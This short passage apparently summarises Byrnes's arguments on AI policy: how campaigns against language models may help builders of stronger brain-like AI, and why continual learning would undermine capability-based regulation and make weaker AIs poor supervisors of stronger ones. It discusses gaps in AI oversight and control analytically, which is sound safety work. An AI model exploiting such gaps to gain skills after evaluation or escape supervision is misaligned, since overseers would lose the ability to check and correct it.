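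Campaigns against language models could increase the danger. Byrnes complains that researchers trying to replace language models with something more powerful can present themselves as allies of people who want to pause AI, because both groups dislike language models. These researchers often describe their work as making AI more controllable or interpretable, and he thinks most of them are sincere.

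Laws could regulate AI by tested ability instead of computing power, which would cover any method. But a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, whereas a brain-like AI would keep learning. It might lack a dangerous skill when tested and learn it a month later, so regulators would have to keep testing it for as long as it ran. Continued learning would also make it harder for a weaker AI to supervise a stronger one. If the stronger AI had spent six months planning a new company, the weaker one couldn't judge even one decision without first learning much of what the stronger one had learned.
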